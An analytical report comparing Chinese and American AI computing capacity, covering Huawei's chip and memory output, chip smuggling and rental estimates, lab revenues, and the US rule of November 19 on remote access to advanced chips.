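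The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM now looks optimistic. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei hadn't named the source of the HBM it was shipping. Epoch AI itself allows five months between a memory wafer and a finished Ascend, so the HBM3E that CXMT starts making this winter will reach customers next spring or later.

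Even if none of the 240,000 arrived this year, Huawei's output would only fall from 3.8% of Nvidia's to 3.3%. At the other extreme of Epoch's confidence intervals, it would be 6%. An error in one source of memory can't change this ratio much, because Nvidia makes about four times as many chips and each is equivalent to nearly seven Ascends.

### Why more memory won't close the gap by 2028

Huawei can't count on another stockpile, so Epoch AI also models how many chips Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. The model uses SemiAnalysis' forecast that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of this memory at first and 65% by 2028, as other designers compete for it, plus all the HBM that XMC makes.

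Under these assumptions, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM grows from 120,000 H100e in 2026 to around 1 million in 2028. But Nvidia's output grows to nearly 100 million, so Huawei still makes only 1% as much. The table breaks Nvidia's lead in compute into its lead in memory multiplied by its lead in compute per gigabyte, and does the same for bandwidth.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei's Chinese-HBM output | 2026 | 2028 |
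|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per GB of memory | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total compute | about 200× | about 100× |
| Bandwidth per GB of memory | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

CXMT's growth closes most of the gap in memory, but Nvidia's newer chips do far more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory. By 2028, weak chips are nearly as big a problem for Huawei as scarce memory. Huawei could put more logic beside each gigabyte, but that would take more wafers from SMIC. The 2028 figures depend on how much memory Nvidia puts in its Rubin Ultra chip. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB, but reports range from 192 GB to 1 terabyte. If Nvidia uses more than 256 GB, it will get fewer chips from the same supply of HBM, and its lead will be smaller.

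Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth. Its chips with Chinese HBM provide 1.4% of Nvidia's bandwidth in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Including its other Ascend chips, Huawei's 2026 output has the bandwidth of about 1.15 million H100s, or between 5 and 6% of Nvidia's total.

Huawei may have trouble growing in 2027. If its output from Chinese HBM rises at a steady rate between 2026 and 2028, it will be about 350,000 H100e in 2027. Another 750,000 950PRs would bring the total to 730,000 H100e, which is less than in 2026, because Huawei will no longer be making 910Cs with stockpiled HBM. This is a rough calculation, and Huawei could make up the difference with more slow-memory chips or more smuggled HBM. But Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

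### What the optimists count

Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had access to enough logic dies to make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if HBM were unlimited, so their figure doesn't contradict Epoch's 1.5 million. They expected CXMT's actual HBM to be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, which is close to Epoch's 240,000. The two estimates differ mainly in how they treat slower memory, which Patel and colleagues considered unsuitable for leading models but Huawei has since put into half of its chips.

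Even 5 million 910Cs would equal only 3.8 million H100e, about a sixth of Nvidia's output this year. A report summarised by the research firm TrendForce uses a more generous forecast of chip numbers, with 2 million Huawei chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, but still puts Huawei at 4% and then 2% of Nvidia's compute, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that the best American chip will go from five times as powerful as Huawei's best to 17 times by 2027.

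Huawei's plans are more ambitious. It will launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). But SMIC will make the 960 with the same process as the 950. If Huawei doubles performance mainly by using twice as much silicon, it gets more compute per chip but not per wafer.

Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting many of them. TechNode's *Huawei launches new SuperPoDs and SuperClusters at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025) describes a system of 8,192 Ascend 950s, which Huawei can combine into clusters of more than 500,000 chips, and a later design for more than a million 960s. Nvidia's current racks tightly connect only 72 chips. But half a million 950s would provide only about 250,000 H100e, less than Anthropic's Indiana site had in June 2025, and would use a third of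 Huawei's 2026 production.

Nvidia's rack also lets every chip exchange data with any other at full speed, even when all 72 do so at once. Huawei can't build such a network for thousands of chips, so distant chips share links that may be congested. This can work well if the software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei is most competitive, but Huawei doesn't publish the measurements needed to tell how well these systems perform.

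Cambricon, probably the most important Chinese designer after Huawei, shipped an estimated 142,000 chips in 2025, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026). Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI chip production at about 80% by compute. If that still holds, all Chinese designers together will make about 1.1 million H100e in 2026, just under 5% of Nvidia's output. The designers can't all grow quickly at once, because they compete for SMIC's wafers and CXMT's memory. Their chips also use different software, so a lab can't easily combine them in one training run.

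### Can Chinese chips train frontier models?

Until recently, Chinese labs rarely trained language models on Chinese chips. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western chips. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware, iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, came out in January 2024.

In the best-known failure, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia chips, Epoch AI reports.

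Software is a large part of the problem. Developers program Nvidia's chips through a platform called CUDA, which is more than a decade older than CANN, Huawei's equivalent. In 2025, CANN's users complained of frequent crashes and poor documentation. Huawei has since released much of CANN's code and designed the 950 to support CUDA's style of programming. But Huawei counted only 5,270 monthly active developers in September, according to AsiaOne. CANN would improve faster if more labs trained models on it and reported bugs, but they have little reason to do so while they can still get Nvidia chips.

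The best evidence that Chinese chips can train large models is LongCat 2.0, which Meituan, a delivery company, trained on more than 50,000 of them. The model has 1.6 trillion weights but uses about 48 billion for each token. Training takes roughly six FLOP per active weight per token, so training on 35 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ FLOP. Cunningham infers from Meituan's remarks about memory that the chips were similar to Huawei's old 910B, and estimates that the run took about 33 days at 30% utilisation.

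Meituan says it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model, which suggests it managed the hardware well. But it hasn't disclosed the run's length or actual utilisation, so we can't tell how efficient the training was. LongCat performs about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the frontier.

DeepSeek's V4, previewed in April 2026, is a less clear case. It was reportedly trained partly on Huawei's Ascend chips, but that could mean only post-training, the later stages that refine a model's behaviour. Much of post-training is generating and grading answers, which is similar to inference. In a leaked conversation with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the lab had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to some 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham finds that these could handle DeepSeek's inference and much of its post-training. There is no good evidence that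 Huawei chips were used for V4's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. DeepSeek and Moonshot, another leading Chinese lab, still seem to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

Liang's ratio of four to one is about right for inference but not for training. Cunningham estimates that one of Nvidia's GB300s, which contain the B300 chip, does the work of about three Ascend 950DTs in inference and eight to ten in training. At the training rate, all of Huawei's 2026 chips could do about as much training as 400,000 H100s, half of what their rated speed suggests. The real figure is probably lower, because the 950PR's slow memory makes it poorly suited to training.

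A determined lab could still train a strong model on Ascend 950DTs. Cunningham estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K3 needed 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training, which 50,000 950DTs could do in about 49 days. The same number of GB300s would take five days. The final run may be only a fifth of the compute used to develop a model, so the lab would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascends for much of a year. That is between a sixth and a third of the 950DTs in Epoch's 2026 estimate. China could therefore supply a few such projects with its own chips if it concentrated the chips in a few labs and the systems ran reliably for months.

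### Electricity and the Horinger site

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses Chinese chips to provide about 81,000 H100e on 170 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, the largest American site. Horinger provides about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with 1,210 for Blackwell, so it needs two and a half times as much electricity for the same compute.

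One building at the site was structurally complete in February 2025, apart from some cooling towers, but didn't start operating until May 2026. A shortage of chips would explain the delay, but the missing cooling equipment might too. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100e in early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million.

China can easily supply the extra electricity. It generates about 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than twice as much as the United States. At Horinger's efficiency, all the chips that Huawei makes in 2026 would draw less than 2 GW, or under 0.2% of China's generation if they ran all year. American labs, by contrast, are buying gas generators and waiting years for grid connections.

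But cheap power only makes up for the inefficiency of the chips China has. Cheap power would be a real advantage if China could get many more chips, whether from its own factories or from abroad. Even the 5 million 910Cs that Huawei could make with unlimited HBM would need only about 8 GW, and China could probably supply that power much sooner than the memory.

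## How many foreign chips do Chinese labs use, and how do they get them?

Chinese developers probably still get most of their compute from foreign chips, nearly all of them Nvidia's. They buy these chips under US licences, smuggle them, or rent them in other countries. By August 2026, Chinese companies had received only about 20,000 licensed H200s, the best Nvidia chip they may legally import. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in far more, equivalent to around 660,000 H100s through 2025. Nobody has a good count of rented chips, but a single cluster that ByteDance rents may provide almost as much compute as all the smuggled chips.

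### Licensed imports

After the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023, Nvidia released the H20, which was slow enough to stay within the limits. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export it. Measured by arithmetic speed, these chips amounted to only about 220,000 H100e, so the buyers paid roughly $80,000 per H100e. The H20 was better value than this suggests, because it has slightly more memory bandwidth than the H100 and is good at decode.

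The US lifted the H20 restrictions in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip itself, and sales didn't resume.

President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is nearly seven times as fast as the H20. Nvidia got its first licences early in 2026, and by May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but none had received a chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* attributes the delay to contradictory rules: the US required buyers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing had told Chinese companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad.

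Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China began in the summer. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress on July 14 that "very few" had arrived, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The US was still approving new buyers then, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. A few other companies expected similar batches, so the total may be somewhat higher now.

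The US had cleared ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, so they had received a tenth of what they could buy. If all ten or so approved companies have the same allowance, the US has permitted about 1 million H100e, more than Huawei's whole output in 2026, and China has let in about 2% of the permitted amount. After the first shipments, Nvidia still forecast no data centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

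China now issues import licences case by case and wants most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) reports that companies may send the chips to Hong Kong, but that Hong Kong doesn't have enough electricity to run them. The 180,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent haven't yet received would need about 260 MW.

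Beijing wants to protect sales of Chinese chips. In the short run this deprives Chinese labs of a lot of compute, because Huawei can't make enough chips to replace the H200s the labs don't get.

### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

Epoch AI estimates chip smuggling in two ways, by counting chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains and by counting chips for sale on China's grey market. The two estimates should roughly agree, since smugglers have to obtain each chip before delivering it to a buyer.

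For the first estimate, Epoch AI collected indictments and press reports that describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips (282,000 H100e). Two cases make up nearly 90% of that compute. In the first, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips (about 141,000 H100e) through a front company. In the second, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres. The 50,000 missing chips would provide about 111,000 H100e.

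Some of these chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers there, though it suggests that most of the rest followed. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of them did, and it allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips did. It also assumes reports of smuggling are about 80% accurate. But many smugglers don't get caught. Epoch AI guesses that investigators and journalists have detected 25% of the diversion, with a range of 10 to 80%, partly because authorities detect similar shares of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

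A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the total depends on that guess. If three quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China, adding the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100e. Multiplying by the 80% accuracy rate reduces this to about 150,000, and dividing by the detection rate gives the total.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total through 2025 (H100e) |
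|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, which is nearly the same range. Better evidence about the known cases would therefore hardly narrow the interval.

Epoch AI estimates the size of the grey market by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. Vendors are fairly easy to find because Chinese law doesn't forbid them to sell these chips. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops. Their sales are much harder to estimate, and Epoch AI assumes between about 200 and 12,000 chips per vendor in a normal year. It then adds a margin for buyers who bypass the vendors, and gets a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

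Averaging the two simulations gives the headline median of 660,000 H100e, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the interval, perhaps too much, because both estimates may include some of the same chips. The median is about a third of China's total compute at the end of 2025, and at the upper end, smuggled chips would make up more than half. Most of them arrived in 2025, when the H20 ban made smuggling more attractive and Blackwell chips became available.

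Other estimates are similar. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but that the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025. These estimates aren't independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based its grey-market model on CNAS's, so they could all share the same mistake.

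Researchers can document very little of this trade directly. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia from 2023 to 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, about half a percent of the value of the alleged Supermicro scheme.

Some smuggled chips go to buyers other than AI labs. C4ADS found universities and research institutes buying them. According to Epoch AI, one broker arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff, who were supposed to check that the equipment was properly installed.

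### What customs records add

Customs records offer a way to look for smuggling without relying on arrests. When a server goes from Malaysia to China, Malaysian customs should record an export and Chinese customs an import. Smugglers have good reason to lie to Malaysian customs, especially since Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025. They have less reason to lie to Chinese customs if China doesn't object to the chips. Smuggling should therefore make China's recorded imports from Malaysia larger than Malaysia's recorded exports to China.

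The gap Juniewicz found for 2024–25 is $3.2 billion. At the Supermicro scheme's price of about $18,000 per H100e, that would buy about 180,000 H100e, a bit more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggled compute.

In October, Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million of servers with AI chips that the shipper had declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Mislabeling like this can keep servers out of the export figures.

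But a mismatch can also have innocent causes. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) find in *No Red Flags* that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping there. They explain that China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it goes next. If a server is made in Taiwan and sent to China through Malaysia, China counts it as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. This difference could also explain part of the Malaysian gap. For example, China could count a legal H20 server assembled in Malaysia and sent through Hong Kong as an import from Malaysia, even if Malaysia recorded no export to China.

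Nanos and colleagues also look at prices, because the customs category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to export and much cheaper. The servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade data cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, about the price of an AI server. The average rose sharply in 2026. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the public trade data include at least $11 billion of suspicious shipments this year.

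Licensed H200s can't explain much of that. The 20,000 that arrived by August would fill 2,500 eight-chip servers, worth about $1 billion in total. The high prices are therefore good evidence that many AI servers are entering China outside the licensing system. But they don't show which chips the servers contain or who uses them, and an average price can't prove that any particular shipment was illegal. The data also miss chips that smugglers declare as something else.

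SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Nanos and colleagues work, estimates a much larger total of more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips in China. It compares the number of chips leaving factories with the number it can find in data centres outside China. Chips in warehouses or in data centres it doesn't know about would also create a gap between the two numbers. Outsiders can't easily check the figure because the firm sells its detailed data only to subscribers.

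Still, the 1.5 GW estimate is closer to Epoch AI's than it looks. At 690 to 1,210 H100e per megawatt, 1.5 GW is 1.0 to 1.8 million H100e. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 covers only the period through 2025. If the $11 billion of suspicious shipments in 2026 were all AI servers at the Supermicro price, they would add about 600,000, for a total of nearly 1.3 million. Smuggled chips would then have given China about two thirds as much new compute in 2026 as Huawei's factories did.

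### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can also take their data to chips abroad. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Fortune (2025). The engineers' company had previously signed the rental agreement through a Singapore subsidiary. When Singapore became stricter, the Malaysian data centre asked the company to register a local company instead, Tom's Hardware reports.

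Although carrying the data by hand is awkward, the trained model is easy to bring home. A model as large as Meituan's LongCat 2.0, with 1.6 trillion weights, takes up about 1.6 terabytes at 8 bits per weight, which fits on one hard drive. For smaller jobs, or to serve customers, a company can connect to the rented chips over the internet.

Renting chips remotely was generally legal until late 2026, because US export controls covered the movement of chips rather than their remote use. The data centre's owner kept the chips and sold the Chinese customer only computing time. Providers still had to check for sanctioned customers and forbidden uses, such as military ones. But *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that there was no cap on how much a customer could rent, even of Blackwell chips that it couldn't legally import. According to Nanos and colleagues, Chinese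 companies could even build data centres in the United States and use them from China.

The law was less clear about chips that Chinese companies owned abroad. In May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance on a possible loophole that may have let their foreign subsidiaries buy Blackwells. Kessler later told Congress that companies without a licence for such chips should report the violation themselves, but members of Congress complained that the guidance seemed to let the companies keep the chips. A US rule of November 19 has since closed the rental loophole, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

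We don't know how much compute Chinese companies rented. Cloud providers don't publish the figure and apparently don't report it to the US government. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government can't find out unless it requires providers to check who their customers are. This uncertainty also affects the smuggling estimates. If Megaspeed's 86,000 remaining chips served Chinese customers from Malaysia, they provided more compute than all the licensed H200s, without any smuggling.

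ByteDance probably gained the most from renting. SemiAnalysis has described it as the largest customer of the American cloud company Oracle. Their largest shared cluster, in Southeast Asia, was on course to reach perhaps 250,000 B300e in the summer of 2026. That is over 600,000 H100e, or about 60 times the computing power of the licensed H200s ByteDance had received.

ByteDance was well placed to do this because it owns TikTok, which had already given it large foreign subsidiaries and an ordinary business reason to rent data centres abroad. It also needs an unusual amount of compute for inference. Its Doubao chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, and its cloud handled about half of the tokens processed by models on China's public clouds in 2025. Tencent's capital spending fell that year because it couldn't get enough AI chips, whereas Alibaba had its own chip designs and better access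 to foreign data centres, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*.

Rhodium Group's scenarios imply, as a rough estimate, that Chinese firms would have only about half as much compute in 2027 if the US stopped smuggling and remote access and cancelled the H200 licences.

### What Chinese labs can afford

Even with unlimited access to foreign chips, Chinese labs couldn't buy or rent as many as their American competitors, because they earn much less. Six leading Chinese AI firms together have about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The table gives estimates of annualised revenue (recent monthly revenue multiplied by 12) as of about September 2026.

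| Company | Annualised AI revenue |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |
| DeepSeek | $0.5–1 billion |

DeepSeek's figure is a range because Epoch AI and Rhodium Group disagree. Rhodium Group's lower figure appears in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to their models, so they leave out much of what the companies earn from AI through advertising and cloud services.

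Low prices are part of the reason for the gap. About 6% of MiniMax's app users pay, roughly the same share as for ChatGPT, but Chinese subscriptions are cheaper. Chinese labs also give away the weights of many of their models, which lets other companies sell the same models for less. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, Zhipu's share of the traffic for its GLM 5.3 Flash fell from 88% to 22% within 20 days, by which time 26 competitors were offering it (张, *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*). Customers also spend a lot on DeepSeek's models, but only about 8% of that goes to DeepSeek.

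China's big technology companies can pay for AI from their other businesses. Rhodium Group expects Chinese AI capital spending of $139 billion in 2026 and $193 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure is about a sixth of the US total of around $800 billion. Chips seem to limit these companies more than money does. Huawei expects only $12 billion of AI chip revenue this year, less than a tenth of the Chinese spending forecast for 2026, although chips are usually the most expensive part of an AI data centre. In the second quarter, Tencent made 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments, nearly as much as its capital spending of 59 billion yuan.

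But money is getting tighter for Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu too. Their combined free cash flow was 170 billion yuan in 2025 and negative 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026.

Independent labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have no shopping site or advertising business, so they depend on investors. The leading ones raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 9 billion yuan in all of 2025, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At that rate, everything these labs raised would cover Anthropic's compute for about eight months. The money would buy even less on the grey market, where Nvidia chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

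The labs' fundraising depends on a strong stock market, and the Chinese state may not replace private investors if they lose interest. State funds provide about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI, but Rhodium Group expects any further increase to go mainly to chipmakers rather than labs.

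## How large is the US lead in compute, and what could change it in 2027?

The leading American AI developers have roughly ten times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones. *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Pilz and Khan, 2026) estimates that the five largest American developers have an average of 1.37 million B300-equivalent chips, compared with 130,000 for the five largest Chinese developers. The 80% interval for the ratio is 6 to 18. American labs are adding compute so quickly that the gap will probably widen in 2027 unless Chinese labs get many more foreign chips. US policy on exported and rented chips could substantially widen or narrow the gap.

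### The five largest developers on each side

Together, the five American developers would have about 6.9 million B300e, or 17 million H100e. Epoch AI's total for five American labs was 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. If Pilz and Khan count the same labs, the labs' compute grew about 2.8-fold in a year, and they now use about 36% of an estimated world operating stock of 48 million H100e, compared with 38% a year earlier. The similar shares suggest that the two estimates are consistent, but this is only weak evidence that they are right, because both probably start from much of the same public data.

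Individual labs differ widely from the averages. In B300e, the ranges given earlier are about 2.0–2.8 million for OpenAI and 1.2–2.0 million for Anthropic. OpenAI alone may therefore have three to four times as much compute as the five Chinese developers combined.

ByteDance is probably far ahead of the other Chinese developers. Its largest rented cluster may have 250,000 B300e, nearly twice the Chinese average of 130,000, though its AI lab, Seed, may have to share that cluster with the rest of the company. DeepSeek is probably well below the average. According to its founder, its Huawei chips are equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia chips, so it would need well over 100,000 B300s more to reach the average.

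The Chinese total is also much less certain than the American one. If the American average is right, the five Chinese developers have 380,000 B300e in total at a ratio of 18, and 1.14 million at a ratio of 6. The difference is 760,000 B300e, or 1.9 million H100e, which is about twice Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 (880,000 H100e). Better information about rented and smuggled chips would therefore narrow the range more than better information about Huawei's factories.

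### Why the published ratios differ

Pilz and Khan also estimate that the US as a whole has about eleven times as much compute as China if chips are counted by location, and eight times as much if they are counted by user. Among the top labs, the US lead in memory bandwidth is about sixfold. Rhodium Group estimates a gap of six to seven times, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), estimates roughly seven.

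Comparing annual production gives a far larger US lead. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith cites IFP's estimates that the United States would produce about 6.89 million B300e in 2026 and Huawei 62,000 to 160,000. Epoch AI's higher estimate for Huawei, about 350,000 B300e, would lower the ratio of US to Huawei production to about 20.

| US lead | Source | What it compares |
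|---|---|---|
| About 11× | Pilz and Khan | Chips located in each country |
| About 10× | Pilz and Khan | Average compute of the five largest developers |
| About 8× | Pilz and Khan | Chips that each country's companies use, wherever they are |
| About 6× | Pilz and Khan | Memory bandwidth of the top labs' chips |
| About 7× | Epoch AI | Location of the world's AI compute since 2022 (72% and 10%) |
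| 6–7× | Rhodium Group | Chips located in the US and chips available to Chinese firms anywhere |
| About 7× | Freedom Frequency | Each country's total compute capacity |
| 43–111× | IFP, cited by Feith | US output and Huawei's output in 2026 |

Most of these figures are compatible. The drop from 11 to 8 reflects the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If China has one unit of compute at home and American companies use 11, renting about 0.4 units abroad lowers the ratio to 8. The ratio for the top labs is higher than 8 because Chinese compute is spread over more companies, and much of it runs shopping sites and video feeds.

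The US lead is smaller in memory bandwidth (sixfold) than in arithmetic (tenfold) because Chinese labs own many chips with weak arithmetic but fast memory. The two ratios imply that Chinese labs' chips have about 1.7 times as much bandwidth per unit of arithmetic as American labs' chips, which is plausible for a mixture of H20s, H200s and Ascends. The sixfold figure is the better guide to how many users each side can serve, and the tenfold figure is better for training.

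Rhodium Group's ratio counts US compute by location and Chinese compute by user. Epoch AI's shares give almost the same ratio if the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad are added to China's share. If those chips make up another 1 to 2% of the world's compute, the ratio is 72 to 11 or 12, which is between 6 and 6.5.

Epoch AI's estimate of a sevenfold lead is harder to reconcile with Pilz and Khan's elevenfold estimate, because both count chips by location. Epoch AI's figure includes chips from as far back as 2022, when China could still buy more of them, and the two estimates may also differ in how they count smuggled chips. An elevenfold lead would shrink to sevenfold if China had about one and a half times as many chips, and the uncertainty about smuggling is nearly large enough to allow that.

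Epoch AI's figures also put 18% of the world's AI compute outside the US and China, almost twice China's share. Rules on renting matter so much because a Chinese company that can rent freely in these other countries, such as Malaysia and Brazil, has access to more chips than there are in China.

### How the gap would change without new imports

OpenAI's forecast for 2027 implies that its compute will roughly double. If the other four American labs also double theirs, the five Chinese developers will have to add another 650,000 B300e, or 1.6 million H100e, to keep the ratio from rising above 10.

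The five developers would have trouble getting that many chips. The rough projection given earlier has Huawei making about 730,000 H100e in 2027. Smugglers may have brought in another 600,000 in 2026. Even if smuggling continues at that rate and the five developers get all of these chips, they would still not have enough. If they get half, the ratio rises to about 15.

Foreign chips could change this ratio considerably. The US has permitted exports of perhaps 1 million H200s, but China has let in almost none of them. If the five Chinese developers got all of them tomorrow, the ratio would fall from 10 to between 6 and 7. If ByteDance instead lost its cluster of 250,000 B300e, the ratio would rise to about 17, assuming Pilz and Khan count the whole cluster in their estimate.

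### The US rule of November 19

The US government has now restricted the rental of chips abroad. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, though the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official documents.)

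**Remote access.** Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any foreign data centre if they know that it will provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule depends on where the customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a Singapore subsidiary. The requirement also covers chips already abroad, so a data centre in Malaysia that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence before it rents a large number of them to a Chinese company.

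The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of its number format. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts. An H100 has about 15,800 TPP (1,979 × 8) and a B300 about 54,000 (13,500 × 4), so the limit is around 760 H100s or 220 B300s (about three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks). ByteDance's rented cluster is more than 1,000 times this limit.

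A lab could do useful experiments on 220 B300s, but it couldn't train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Pre-training Kimi K3 on 220 B300s would take about three years, based on Cunningham's estimate for that model.

The limit applies to each data centre, and to groups of data centres that share work over a network. A Chinese company might be able to stay below it by renting a few racks at each of many unconnected sites. This wouldn't help with a large training run, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could work quite well for inference.

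Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to five countries with a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the US and the exporter reports the shipments. Microsoft can therefore still equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian cloud company can't. This part of the rule targets smuggling by letting US officials examine a buyer before the chips leave.

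**Foreign foundries.** A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs. US rules already presumed that an advanced chip was a restricted AI chip unless the foundry or the company that packaged it could show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to show this, depending on where the chip's designer and the designer's parent company are based. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from having their own designs made abroad, as Huawei did at TSMC.

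### Exceptions and legal status

Under the rule, BIS will consider each application for remote access separately, so the administration could approve many rentals without changing the text.

It also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose posts on social media or products in online shops. This could matter a lot to ByteDance and Alibaba, which run some of the world's largest recommender systems. The exemption will also be difficult to police, because the same Nvidia chips can rank videos one week and train a language model the next. To tell the difference, a regulator would need to know what software the chips are running.

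Data centres inside the United States are another large gap. A sale to a company operating in the United States isn't an export, even if the company's parent is foreign, so BIS has few tools to restrict remote access there (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Nanos and colleagues pointed out after the rule took effect that Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from China.

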